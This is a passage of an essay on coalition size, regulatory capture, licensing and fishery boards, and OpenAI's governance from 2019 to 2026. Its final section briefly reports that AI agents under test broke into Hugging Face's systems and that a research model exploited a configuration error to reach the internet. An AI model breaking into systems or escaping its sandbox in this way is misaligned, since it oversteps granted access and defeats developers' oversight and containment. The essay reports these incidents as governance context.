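Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, then used the new measure to study 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in office. They argue that a new leader's supporters expect her to replace many of them, so she has to reward them well. As she replaces the ones she distrusts, the rest feel safer and accept less. The effect is small compared with the differences between political systems, but it gives some support to fixed terms for the chair of a rule-making body. The study adds less to the case that coalition size matters, since Melnick and colleagues got similar results using a standard democracy index instead. Several of their policy measures also come from V-Dem, so any bias in its data could affect both those measures and the new one.

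Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses the group's size. PoliSciData's *Small Coalitions Secure Loyalty Through Private Goods; Large Ones Use Public Benefits* summarises an experiment in which participants led their groups in games against other groups, distributed the winnings and then stood for re-election. Leaders of large groups relied heavily on public goods, while leaders of small groups paid particular members.

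Even where a larger coalition changes what leaders do, only the coalition's members may benefit. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the theory's prediction about public goods depends on a few modelling choices that its core assumptions don't justify. Without those choices, leaders of more inclusive systems may provide club goods instead. For example, a director who needed the votes of 200 AI companies might give them an excellent database of accidents and deny everyone else access.

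### Why British elites shared the vote

Selectorate theory partly explains why people who already receive favours would agree to a wider vote, even if it makes favours harder to get. A larger coalition dilutes each member's reward, but it also weakens the leader's hold and forces her to spend more. When the coalition is small, the dilution outweighs the other effects, so members resist newcomers. Beyond a certain size, they gain from further growth, even though the leader still loses.

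In Britain, the standard historical case, Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many historians and economists have explained these reforms as concessions to avoid revolution. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a majority of the elite could have wanted reform even without that threat, because it would change what politicians competed over.

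A simplified example shows why. Suppose 20 people can vote, the budget is 100, and spending it on sewers would be worth 6 to each voter. All 20 would prefer the sewers to an equal share of the money, which is 5. But a politician can defeat a rival who promises sewers by promising 9 each to 11 of the voters, and every voter then risks being left out of the 11.

If 20 more people get the vote, a majority takes 21 votes. Dividing 100 units among 21 people gives each less than 5, so a politician who promises sewers, worth 6 to each voter, wins. The original voters each get 6, up from an average of 5. The reform hurts only those who could count on being among the favoured eleven.

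As evidence, Lizzeri and Persico cite the growth of local public spending in the nineteenth century, when towns invested in water supply, sewers and other public health works. They also cite a shift in political competition from patronage towards party programmes. The sequence of events fits their argument, but industrial towns were also growing quickly and suffering epidemics, so their councils had reasons to build sewers regardless of who could vote.

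*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, by Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, also connects Britain's 1832 reform with public goods, but emphasises who pays for them. In theories of this kind, an elite extends the vote when it can't finance a valuable project alone and wants contributions from the new voters. Their willingness to pay is therefore crucial, and in many towns it was low.

### New voters who resisted spending

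Victorian town councils raised much of their money through the rates, a local property tax, so many new voters could expect to pay for whatever the council built. Aidt, Daunton and Dutta (2010), in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales*, compared spending on health-related amenities in municipal boroughs in 1868, 1871 and 1886. They found a U-shaped relationship between the breadth of the local electorate and spending, which fell as the electorate first widened and rose only after it had widened further. They attributed the fall to middle-class taxpayers who wanted low rates.

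In *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure*, Chapman (2018) modeled reform as lowering infrastructure spending if the median voter was middle class before the reform. He tested the model on a national reform of 1894 and found that town councils newly affected by the reform spent less on public goods than those that had become democratic earlier. The difference was largest where middle-class voters had previously been in control.

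His later work, using annual town accounts and detailed records of who could vote, found that spending rose as the vote spread from the rich to the middle class, then fell when the share of adult men who could vote passed about half. A poor household might value clean water and still vote against spending on it, because higher local taxes left less money for food and rent.

Aidt, Daunton and Dutta argue that the middle class resisted spending on public goods, while Chapman's results suggest that the poor did. The studies cover different towns and years, which may explain part of the disagreement. In both accounts, adding voters reduced this spending when the new voters found the tax more painful than the old voters had.

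This is a problem for the earlier numerical examples, which assumed that the budget already existed and only had to be divided. AI rules are often closer to the case of the Victorian towns. If every developer must pay for an outside audit costing $200,000, a company with ten employees may oppose the rule even though it would benefit from fewer accidents. Giving small companies seats on the body could then weaken the rule, even if none of them wanted a special favour.

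Women's suffrage in the United States had a very different result. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, estimated its effects from differences in when states gave women the vote. Local spending on public health rose by roughly 35 per cent within about a year of a suffrage law. The money funded door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

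The fall in child deaths came from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent, as one would expect if the campaigns were responsible. The change was also fast, which makes a slow shift in public attitudes a less likely explanation. Unlike most research on suffrage, Miller's work follows the effect from the vote through the budget to the number of children who survived. In the British studies, higher spending could reflect higher costs rather than better sewers.

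Suffrage reform added many voters in both countries. In Miller's interpretation, women gave more weight to child health than men did, and politicians responded to the new demand. So the preferences of the new voters seem at least as important as their number. This agrees with the result in section 2 that a few public-minded members can do more than many additional members of the usual kind.

### The law of 1/n

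*The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) gives a reason to expect larger bodies to waste more. It considers a legislature in which each member wants a project for their own district and taxpayers everywhere share the cost.

Suppose a harbour costs 100 and is worth 30 to the district that gets it, so it should not be built. In a legislature of three districts that split costs equally, each district would pay 33, so no member asks for a harbour. With five districts, each pays 20, and a member who gets a harbour for her district leaves her voters 10 better off at the other four districts' expense. If all five members support one another's requests, every district pays 100 and gets a harbour worth 30. With ten districts, a member would gain by requesting even a harbour worth 11.

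Weingast and his co-authors also let members choose the size of their projects. It is efficient to expand a project until another dollar of spending would bring the district less than a dollar of benefit. But the district pays only 1/n of the cost, so its member wants to keep expanding the project until another dollar would bring less than 1/n of a dollar, which is two cents in a legislature of 50.

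The law of 1/n and selectorate theory make opposite predictions about size because they treat the budget differently. Selectorate theory holds the budget fixed, whereas under the law of 1/n each new member adds a project and total spending grows to cover it. The law of 1/n also assumes that members approve each other's projects. If a bare majority could take all the harbours, the other members would pay taxes and get nothing in return.

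Exemptions from AI rules can work in the same way. Suppose an exemption saves one company 30 in testing costs but adds a risk of accidents that costs the whole industry 100, because a serious accident damages public trust in every company. In a body of three equal companies, the applicant would bear 33 of that cost and wouldn't ask for the exemption, but in a body of five it would bear only 20 and would ask. No budget limits how many exemptions the body can grant, and each one may look small.

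### What happens when councils add seats

Baqir (2002), in *Districting and Government Overspending*, compared cities in the United States and found that those with larger councils had larger governments, as the law of 1/n predicts. The relationship disappeared in cities that concentrated power in the executive, where a mayor with a veto could presumably resist councillors' combined demands. It persisted in cities whose councillors represented the whole city, which is surprising if overspending comes from members seeking projects for their own districts.

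One weakness of these comparisons is that residents who want more from their government may also want more representatives, in which case a large council would accompany high spending without causing it. Some countries set the number of seats by law according to population, which allows a cleaner comparison. A town just above a population threshold gets more councillors than one just below it, although the two are otherwise much alike.

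Studies that used such thresholds reached opposite conclusions. *Government Spending and Legislative Organization* (Egger and Koethenbuerger, 2010) examined 2,056 Bavarian municipalities over 21 years and found that larger councils spent more. *Does the size of the legislature affect the size of government?* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2012) examined local governments in Finland and Sweden and found that each additional councillor reduced spending and revenue by roughly 0.5 per cent.

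Electoral districts don't easily explain the difference. Councillors in both Bavaria and Finland represent the whole municipality, so the textbook version of the law of 1/n fits neither place very well. Councillors may instead seek money for groups such as sports clubs or parents, and those groups may be better organised in some places than in others. A larger council also has more people to check the officials who draw up the budget, which could reduce spending if officials tend to ask for too much. The design could also mislead, because other rules, such as the mayor's pay, sometimes change at the same population thresholds as council size.

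Total spending is also a poor measure of whom a council serves. Lizzeri and Persico interpret higher local spending as a sign that politicians had turned to public goods, while economists who test the law of 1/n interpret it as a sign of waste. Either could be right about a particular town, because the total is consistent with both interpretations. A body that regulates AI may also spend very little, so a better test would be to compare its rules before and after new members joined and count the exemptions.

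### Which model fits a given body

The models disagree mainly because they describe different settings, and a few facts about a body indicate which of them applies.

The first is whether granting one favour leaves less room for others. An agency with 40 inspectors can't assign them all to every member's pet project, so a larger winning coalition makes favours scarcer and a common programme more attractive. Exemptions and delayed deadlines have no such limit, and a larger membership may produce a longer list of them. Enlarging a body could therefore lead its members both to put the inspectors on a shared testing programme and to fill the testing rule with exceptions. A cap on exemptions would make them scarce too, as would a requirement to vote on the whole list at once against a fixed limit on total risk.

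The effect of adding members also depends on whether decisions need their support. If a body that decides by majority grows from nine voting members to 25, the number of votes needed rises from five to 13. If it instead keeps nine seats and lets 1,000 organisations nominate candidates for them, W stays at five, and selectorate theory gives no reason to expect more public goods. The nominees may even become more dependent on whoever picks among them.

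The effect of adding newcomers also depends on what they want and what they will pay. The American women whom Miller studied wanted public health programmes and got them, while the British ratepayers wanted lower rates. A consumer group that joins an AI body doesn't pay directly for testing, so it will probably favour more testing than a start-up would. Knowing who pays makes the group's vote easier to predict than counting seats alone would, but it doesn't show whether the group is right about how much testing is worth the money.

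Finally, one person may be responsible for the total. In Baqir's study, cities with larger councils tended to have larger governments, except where the executive was powerful. A chair who can refuse a package of exemptions might similarly keep a larger AI body from granting more of them. The concern then becomes the chair's own incentives, particularly if the members who want the exemptions also decide whether the chair keeps the job.

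## Regulatory boards on which the regulated vote

Dentists regulate dentistry in many American states, and fishermen help decide how many fish the fleet may catch in federal waters. The boards they serve on show what happens when people have a formal vote on the rules they must obey.

### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with a lot at stake often defeat many people who each have little. Suppose that delaying a safety duty would save each of ten companies $50 million and cost each of 100 million customers $10. The customers would lose $1 billion in total and the companies would gain $500 million, so the delay would do more harm than good. But each company would pay for lobbyists, while few customers would give up an afternoon to save $10. Like Bob and Sally with the radio station in section 1, each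 customer does better by leaving the effort to others.

George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because the state can give them subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors, and that politicians supply these in return for votes and money.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same of AI regulation, with the largest technology companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law, such as contract and tort. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, but it points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It describes at least as great a risk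 from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. If that is right, a commission with seats for all the affected professions might restrict AI mainly to protect their jobs.

Groups with widely shared interests, such as retirees, patients and consumers, have sometimes secured favourable laws. Gunnar Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that such groups have an advantage because their claims seem more legitimate than an industry's.

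Neither Olson nor Stigler needed the industry to have a vote, since lobbying was enough. Licensing boards give it both.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

By 2003, spas and salons in North Carolina were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, according to *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, an account by ABMP, a massage therapists' association. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) says the board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer, so the dentists could win any vote without the other two members. According to another law firm, Mintz (2015), the board sent the whiteners 47 letters telling them to stop.

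The letters led non-dentists to stop offering the service in the state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board for excluding competitors. The board replied that it was protecting consumers and that, as a state agency, it was exempt from competition law.

In *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, the Supreme Court considered whether the law could treat a state board as a private actor because most of its members worked in the market it regulated and were elected by others who did. The Court ruled 6–3 against the board in 2015. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted in the majority opinion that most of the dentists' complaints had been about low prices, while few had mentioned harm to customers.

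Under Kennedy's opinion, states may still put dentists on dental boards. According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*, when a "controlling number" of a board's members are active in the occupation it regulates, the board is exempt from antitrust law only if the state has clearly adopted the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises the board's use of it. North Carolina's law on dentistry did not mention teeth whitening, and nobody in the state government had reviewed the letters. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency whatever its membership, and asked how many dentists made a controlling number.

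Unlike the committee members in section 2, who competed with one another for favours, the dentists on the board all stood to gain from having fewer competitors, and so did the dentists who had elected them. By the narrower definition in section 1, the ban was nearly a collective good, because it benefited almost everyone on the board. Adding ten more dentists would have raised the number of votes needed without making the ban any harder to pass.

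### Public members who are outnumbered or absent

North Carolina's board was typical. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examined the laws behind all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States and found that 1,515 of them, or 85 per cent, must have a majority of members currently licensed by the board. A single type of licence holder has the majority on 69 per cent of all the boards.

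Allensworth also read hundreds of minutes from more than 80 boards, and found that the professionals had even more control in practice. Seats for members of the public were often vacant, and the people who held them often missed meetings. Maine's board for radiologic technology should have had nine members, four of them licence holders, but five long-standing vacancies left it with four members, three of them licence holders. Some laws also limit what public members may vote on. In South Carolina, the public member of the dental board can't vote on licensing examinations, which determine who may compete with the existing dentists.

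A quorum rule can have the same effect. In one of Allensworth's examples, a nursing board has four nurses, two physicians and two consumer members, and can act when five of the eight are present. If only the four nurses and one physician attend, the nurses have a majority that they lack on the full board. She therefore proposes that courts ask whether licence holders, voting together, could decide the matter without anyone else's support.

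The power to appoint can matter as much as the number of seats. Dozens of states require the governor to choose industry members from a list drawn up by the profession's own association, according to *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022), a report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules. The association can therefore exclude anyone it dislikes before the governor chooses.

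We know less about what happens when states add public members. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (Law and Hansen, 2010) compared medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that public oversight did not appear to affect how often they disciplined doctors. Boards with more members and more staff disciplined doctors more often. This is some evidence against relying on public members, but discipline is only one of a board's tasks, and we cannot infer from this finding what would happen if public members had a majority and attended meetings.

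Even then, the other members might follow the professionals' lead. Allensworth notes that members of mixed groups tend to defer to whoever seems to know most, so a minority of licence holders can have a lot of influence. The FTC's guidance after the case accordingly treated a board as controlled by its professionals if the other members habitually deferred to them. Allensworth prefers to count votes, because a court can't easily measure deference and a state needs to know in advance whether its board is lawful.

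At most, her article shows that professionals control the boards. It cites an estimate that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year, but some of that cost would remain if the board members were disinterested, because legislatures decide which occupations need a licence.

### Fishery councils

Fishing is a better test, because Congress changed what the regional fishery councils could decide without replacing the people who vote on them. A 1976 law, now called the Magnuson-Stevens Act, created eight of these councils to manage fishing in federal waters. The voting members include state fishery officials, a federal official and people whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints from governors' lists. Most of the appointed members have come from commercial or recreational fishing. The councils write most of the fishery plans, which the Secretary can approve or reject.

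Fishermen who vote on catch limits can have reason to set them high, even though they benefit from healthy fish stocks. A skipper with a loan due this year needs the income now, and someone else may catch any fish he leaves in the water. Conflict-of-interest rules don't remove this problem, because they stop members from voting only when a decision would benefit them much more than others in the same part of the fleet, and a high catch limit benefits the whole fleet.

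In New England, the council dropped its catch quotas for cod, haddock and yellowtail flounder in 1982 and relied on looser controls, such as rules on net mesh size. By the early 1990s, the stocks had collapsed. The North Pacific council, which manages fisheries off Alaska, also had many members from the industry, yet it regularly kept its catch limits within its scientists' advice long before the law required it to. Industry votes therefore can't fully explain what happened in New England. Alaska's stocks were in better condition, and its fisheries included large companies that expected to fish there for decades, which made catch limits easier to accept.

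Every council had a committee of scientists, but for 30 years a council could set a higher limit than its committee advised. Amendments that Congress passed in 2006 required annual catch limits and barred councils from setting them above the level that their scientists recommended. The councils could still set lower limits and divide the catch between groups such as trawlers and recreational anglers.

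The limits took effect in 2010 for stocks already subject to overfishing, and in 2011 for most others. In the National Marine Fisheries Service's annual reports, the share of assessed stocks subject to overfishing fell from about 17 per cent in 2007 to about 6 per cent in 2023. The share that was overfished, meaning the population was too small, fell more slowly, from about a quarter to just under a fifth. The slower fall is to be expected, because a fleet can cut its catch within a year but a depleted stock may take decades to recover.

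The amendment probably deserves some of the credit, since it forced councils to do what several had avoided. But other changes also helped. Congress had already ordered the councils in 1996 to end overfishing and rebuild depleted stocks, and environmental groups had won lawsuits to enforce that order. Some fisheries had given each boat a fixed share of the catch, which ended the race to catch fish first, and government buyouts had shrunk some fleets. New assessments can also move a stock on or off the list without any change in fishing. Since the new limits applied to every council, there is no unaffected group for comparison.

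Strict limits also failed to rescue some stocks, including New England's cod, which remained badly depleted partly because the Gulf of Maine was warming. Pressure can also shift to officials who still have discretion. In 2017, the Commerce Department extended the season for private anglers catching red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, although it expected them to exceed the catch limit.

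In Cardona and Rubí-Barceló's model in section 2, a committee did better by settling its spending on the public good before it bargained over favours. The 2006 amendment had a similar effect, but it gave the first decision to people outside the bargaining. An AI body could separate its decisions in the same way, with independent scientists setting the highest acceptable risk and the voting members deciding how companies should stay below it. This would be harder than in fishing, where scientists can count fish and have an agreed definition of overfishing. It would also matter who chose the scientists, as the fishery councils appoint their own scientific committees.

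### Electing the regulator

Changing who chooses a regulator can also change its incentives. In most American states, the governor or legislature appoints the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, but in some, the public elects them. Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* that elected commissioners are likely to favor consumers more than appointed ones.

Suppose an appointed commission lets an electricity company overcharge each household by $40 a year. Voters who dislike this can punish only the governor who appointed the commissioners, and they will probably choose a governor based on taxes, schools and crime. The governor therefore loses few votes by appointing commissioners who please the company, which cares about little else and may reward him with donations. If voters elect the commissioners directly, electricity prices are the main issue in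 that race, and a candidate who favours the company has no other policies to attract them. Besley and Coate compared American states over several decades and found that residential electricity prices were lower where voters elected the regulators.

The difference may not be entirely due to elections. Few states switched methods, so the comparison is mostly between states that also differed in their politics and in how they generated electricity. Low prices are also an incomplete measure of the public interest. A commissioner seeking re-election may refuse a price rise that would have paid for maintenance, and may have left office by the time poor maintenance causes blackouts.

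The dentists on North Carolina's dental board were also elected, but by other dentists. Besley and Coate's argument depends on the people who pay the bills choosing the regulator and being able to judge it on that issue alone. Elections for an AI commissioner would work this way only if voters knew enough to tell a protective AI rule from a weak one. That would be harder than judging an electricity regulator, because voters get a bill every month but most would never see the results of a safety test.

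### Capture in AI policy

Research on capture in AI has dealt mainly with influence from outside the decision-making body. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early study, draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, held in January and February 2024. The interviews covered what the public interest required of AI rules, what companies wanted and how they tried to get it. The study counts industry influence as capture only if it led to a policy that harmed the public interest, so lobbying for a good rule, or lobbying unsuccessfully for a bad one, does not qualify.

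Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by the time of the interviews. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that keep out competitors, which Stigler emphasised. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies persuade officials that regulation would help China win an AI race. They named direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9.

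None of the experts suggested that companies were seeking capture through the structure of governing bodies. This may reflect the timing more than the companies' aims, because in early 2024 the United States had hardly any bodies with binding power over general-purpose AI, and so few seats worth seeking. One interviewee did warn about industry's large presence on technical standards bodies, a concern that also applies to the European committees that write AI standards. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have shaped their answers. The counts measure how many of these experts raised each concern, not how well each channel works.

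Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in 100 news articles about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Using a list of 27 patterns, they found 249 instances. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common, as were cases in which companies broke or stretched existing law. This supports the interviewees' concern about agenda-setting, but their definition of capture is much looser than that of Wei and colleagues. It can count a company's claim that a rule stifles innovation even if the claim is right, or if it is wrong and the company loses the vote.

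The best argument for giving companies seats is that they know things a regulator doesn't. Congress put fishermen on the councils partly for their experience, and Wei and colleagues agree that industry can give regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of what is going on. For instance, a developer may know that a proposed test is easy to cheat, while a board without developers might adopt it.

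Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what companies contribute when they can comment but not vote. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

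This weakens the claim that regulators depend on industry for evidence, but only for published evidence. A company's most useful knowledge may be an unpublished record of how its model failed in testing. The company could describe that record without citing anything, or it may prefer to discuss it in a private meeting or keep it secret. A reporting duty would oblige the company to share the record, which a seat on the board would not, and the regulator could then have the information without giving the company a vote.

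## OpenAI's board from 2019 to 2026

Licensing boards give votes to people who profit from the rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried to limit this conflict of interest by putting a nonprofit board in charge of the business and limiting how many directors could own part of it. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned to the job within a week.

### The design of 2019

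OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. It needed billions of dollars for computing, so in 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the nonprofit.

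The nonprofit's board controlled the company and chose its own new members. In March 2019 it had eight directors, three of whom worked for OpenAI. Only a minority of directors, at most three of the eight, could hold a stake in the company at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, as in any decision about payouts.

This was stricter than the fishery councils' rule in section 4, which lets a member vote on a catch limit that benefits the whole fleet. Fortune (2023) described an outright ban on stakes for directors, which doesn't match the 2019 announcement. Both versions covered shares but not other interests, such as a director's job at the company.

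Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. They had no vote on the board, but employees could resign and investors could decline to invest more.

### Four votes against Altman

By the autumn of 2023, the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier in the year and the board had not replaced them, which reduced the number of votes needed for a dismissal from five to four.

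The three outsiders could not dismiss Altman without Sutskever. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that he sent them secret memos that autumn, after weeks of private discussion about whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company. On 17 November the four voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. One investor told Fortune that the board had not kept investors informed.

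No one had a formal right to overturn the decision. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing, offered to hire Altman and everyone who worked for him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and then resigned. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, recounts that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management.

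Many of the signatories also had money at stake. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt, as the campaign group Public Citizen pointed out in a letter to California's attorney general.

Late on 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

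### Power without a vote

Four directors had enough votes to win under the board's rules, but they could not make their decision last. That required most of the staff to keep working under a new chief executive and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computers.

Suppose an engineer could sell her shares for $1 million if Altman returned, but for only $100,000 if he stayed away and her colleagues left. Microsoft has offered her a similar job. She risks little by signing the letter, because she has to leave only if the board refuses to bring him back, and by then her shares will have lost most of their value anyway. Staying behind also becomes less attractive with each colleague who signs. Without Microsoft's offer, she would be risking her salary too, and the directors might doubt that she would leave.

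The version of selectorate theory in section 3 counts only people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. At OpenAI those were the six directors, so the theory would have predicted that Altman's removal was permanent. But the effective winning coalition also included anyone whose departure the organisation could not survive. One can identify these people by asking what the organisation would lose if each party left, and how quickly it could replace them. OpenAI could have replaced one engineer or one small investor within months, but not nearly its entire staff in a week.

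The nonprofit existed to serve "all of humanity", but the public could not make a comparable threat to resign, and users who disliked the outcome could only have switched individually to another chatbot. The 2019 rules kept people with large financial stakes from controlling the vote, but those people had most of the power to reverse the decision.

The money may not explain the outcome. Many employees admired Altman, and some probably thought he would serve the mission better than whoever came next. OpenAI had planned the share sale before Sutskever voted, so the sale can't easily explain why he changed his mind. The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had a serious complaint but did not explain it to the staff, who heard from others that the company would collapse unless Altman returned. If the directors had published their reasons and won over a few senior managers beforehand,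 the board might have kept enough people to survive.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the directors had concluded they could no longer trust Altman because they weren't getting the information they needed to oversee the company. She learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She has also said that Altman didn't tell the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that a company lawyer pressured Toner during the crisis in a way she considered intimidating.

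The company bases its account on an internal review by a law firm, which found that the board had not needed to dismiss Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the review reached that finding and had not shared the report with anyone inside or outside the company. Without the report, outsiders have little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

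Both sides agree that the directors acted because they had lost trust, not because of a particular safety decision. The vote therefore tested whether overseers could remove the person they oversaw, not whether they would choose a public good over a favour, which is the choice Volden and Wiseman modelled. By Toner's account, the directors had struggled even to find out what he was doing.

### The restructuring of 2025

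In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to reduce its nonprofit's control over the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, said the nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder. But the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

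In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributed the change to pressure from her office and California's. Elon Musk, a co-founder, was also suing to stop the conversion, and his lawsuit may have contributed. Investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure, and had reportedly won the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it didn't.

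In October 2025, OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, while investors exchanged their capped returns for ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh its public mission alongside shareholders' interests. Initially, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest.

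The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, regardless of what percentage of the company it owns. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main powers.

| Power | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The Foundation's board alone |
| Removing the company's directors | The Foundation's board, though the text does not make this power exclusive |
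| Changing the mission, selling major assets or creating new voting shares | The company, with the Foundation's written approval |
| Halting the release of a model | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Giving up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board |

The last of these means the Foundation keeps control only as long as its directors want it to. They must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission, which would give the state time to go to court.

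The two boards may also share most of their members, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Under Delaware's terms, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must stay off the company's board from October 2026. If the Foundation had eight directors, the other six could sit on both boards and would be supervising themselves. California's terms require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

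OpenAI also changed its rule on conflicts of interest. In 2019, it restricted who could vote. Under the 2025 terms, all the company's directors may vote on safety and security, but they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' interests. Outsiders will find this harder to check because compliance now depends on what directors were thinking about, which is not recorded anywhere, rather than on who owns stock, which they could check in a share register.

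Not For Private Gain welcomed the new rule but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying. Covering lobbying would have mattered in Illinois, where OpenAI supported the liability shield described in section 1. The directors could consider how much money the bill would save shareholders unless they treated it as a safety issue.

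Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board had tried to in 2023, but its failure supports his conclusion. The new terms give the Foundation clearer legal powers, but they do not stop the staff or a large investor from threatening to leave again.

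### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's safety committee has gained power since the company set it up in May 2024. At first, Altman was one of its leaders and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, it became an independent committee with the authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). Altman left it at the same time.

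The 2025 terms protect this arrangement. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand extra precautions or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. That information may not be enough if management tells the directors as little as Toner says it told her.

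The committee therefore has a veto, and some power to propose because it can demand precautions. Management still decides which models to build and when to ask to release them. In Volden and Wiseman's terms, management makes the proposal, and the committee's influence depends on which proposals it is willing to reject.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI later said it then paused some training for two weeks. It also held back a larger training run until 28 August.

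On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Whoever adopted the framework had therefore already made part of the decision to slow down.

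In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI also withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

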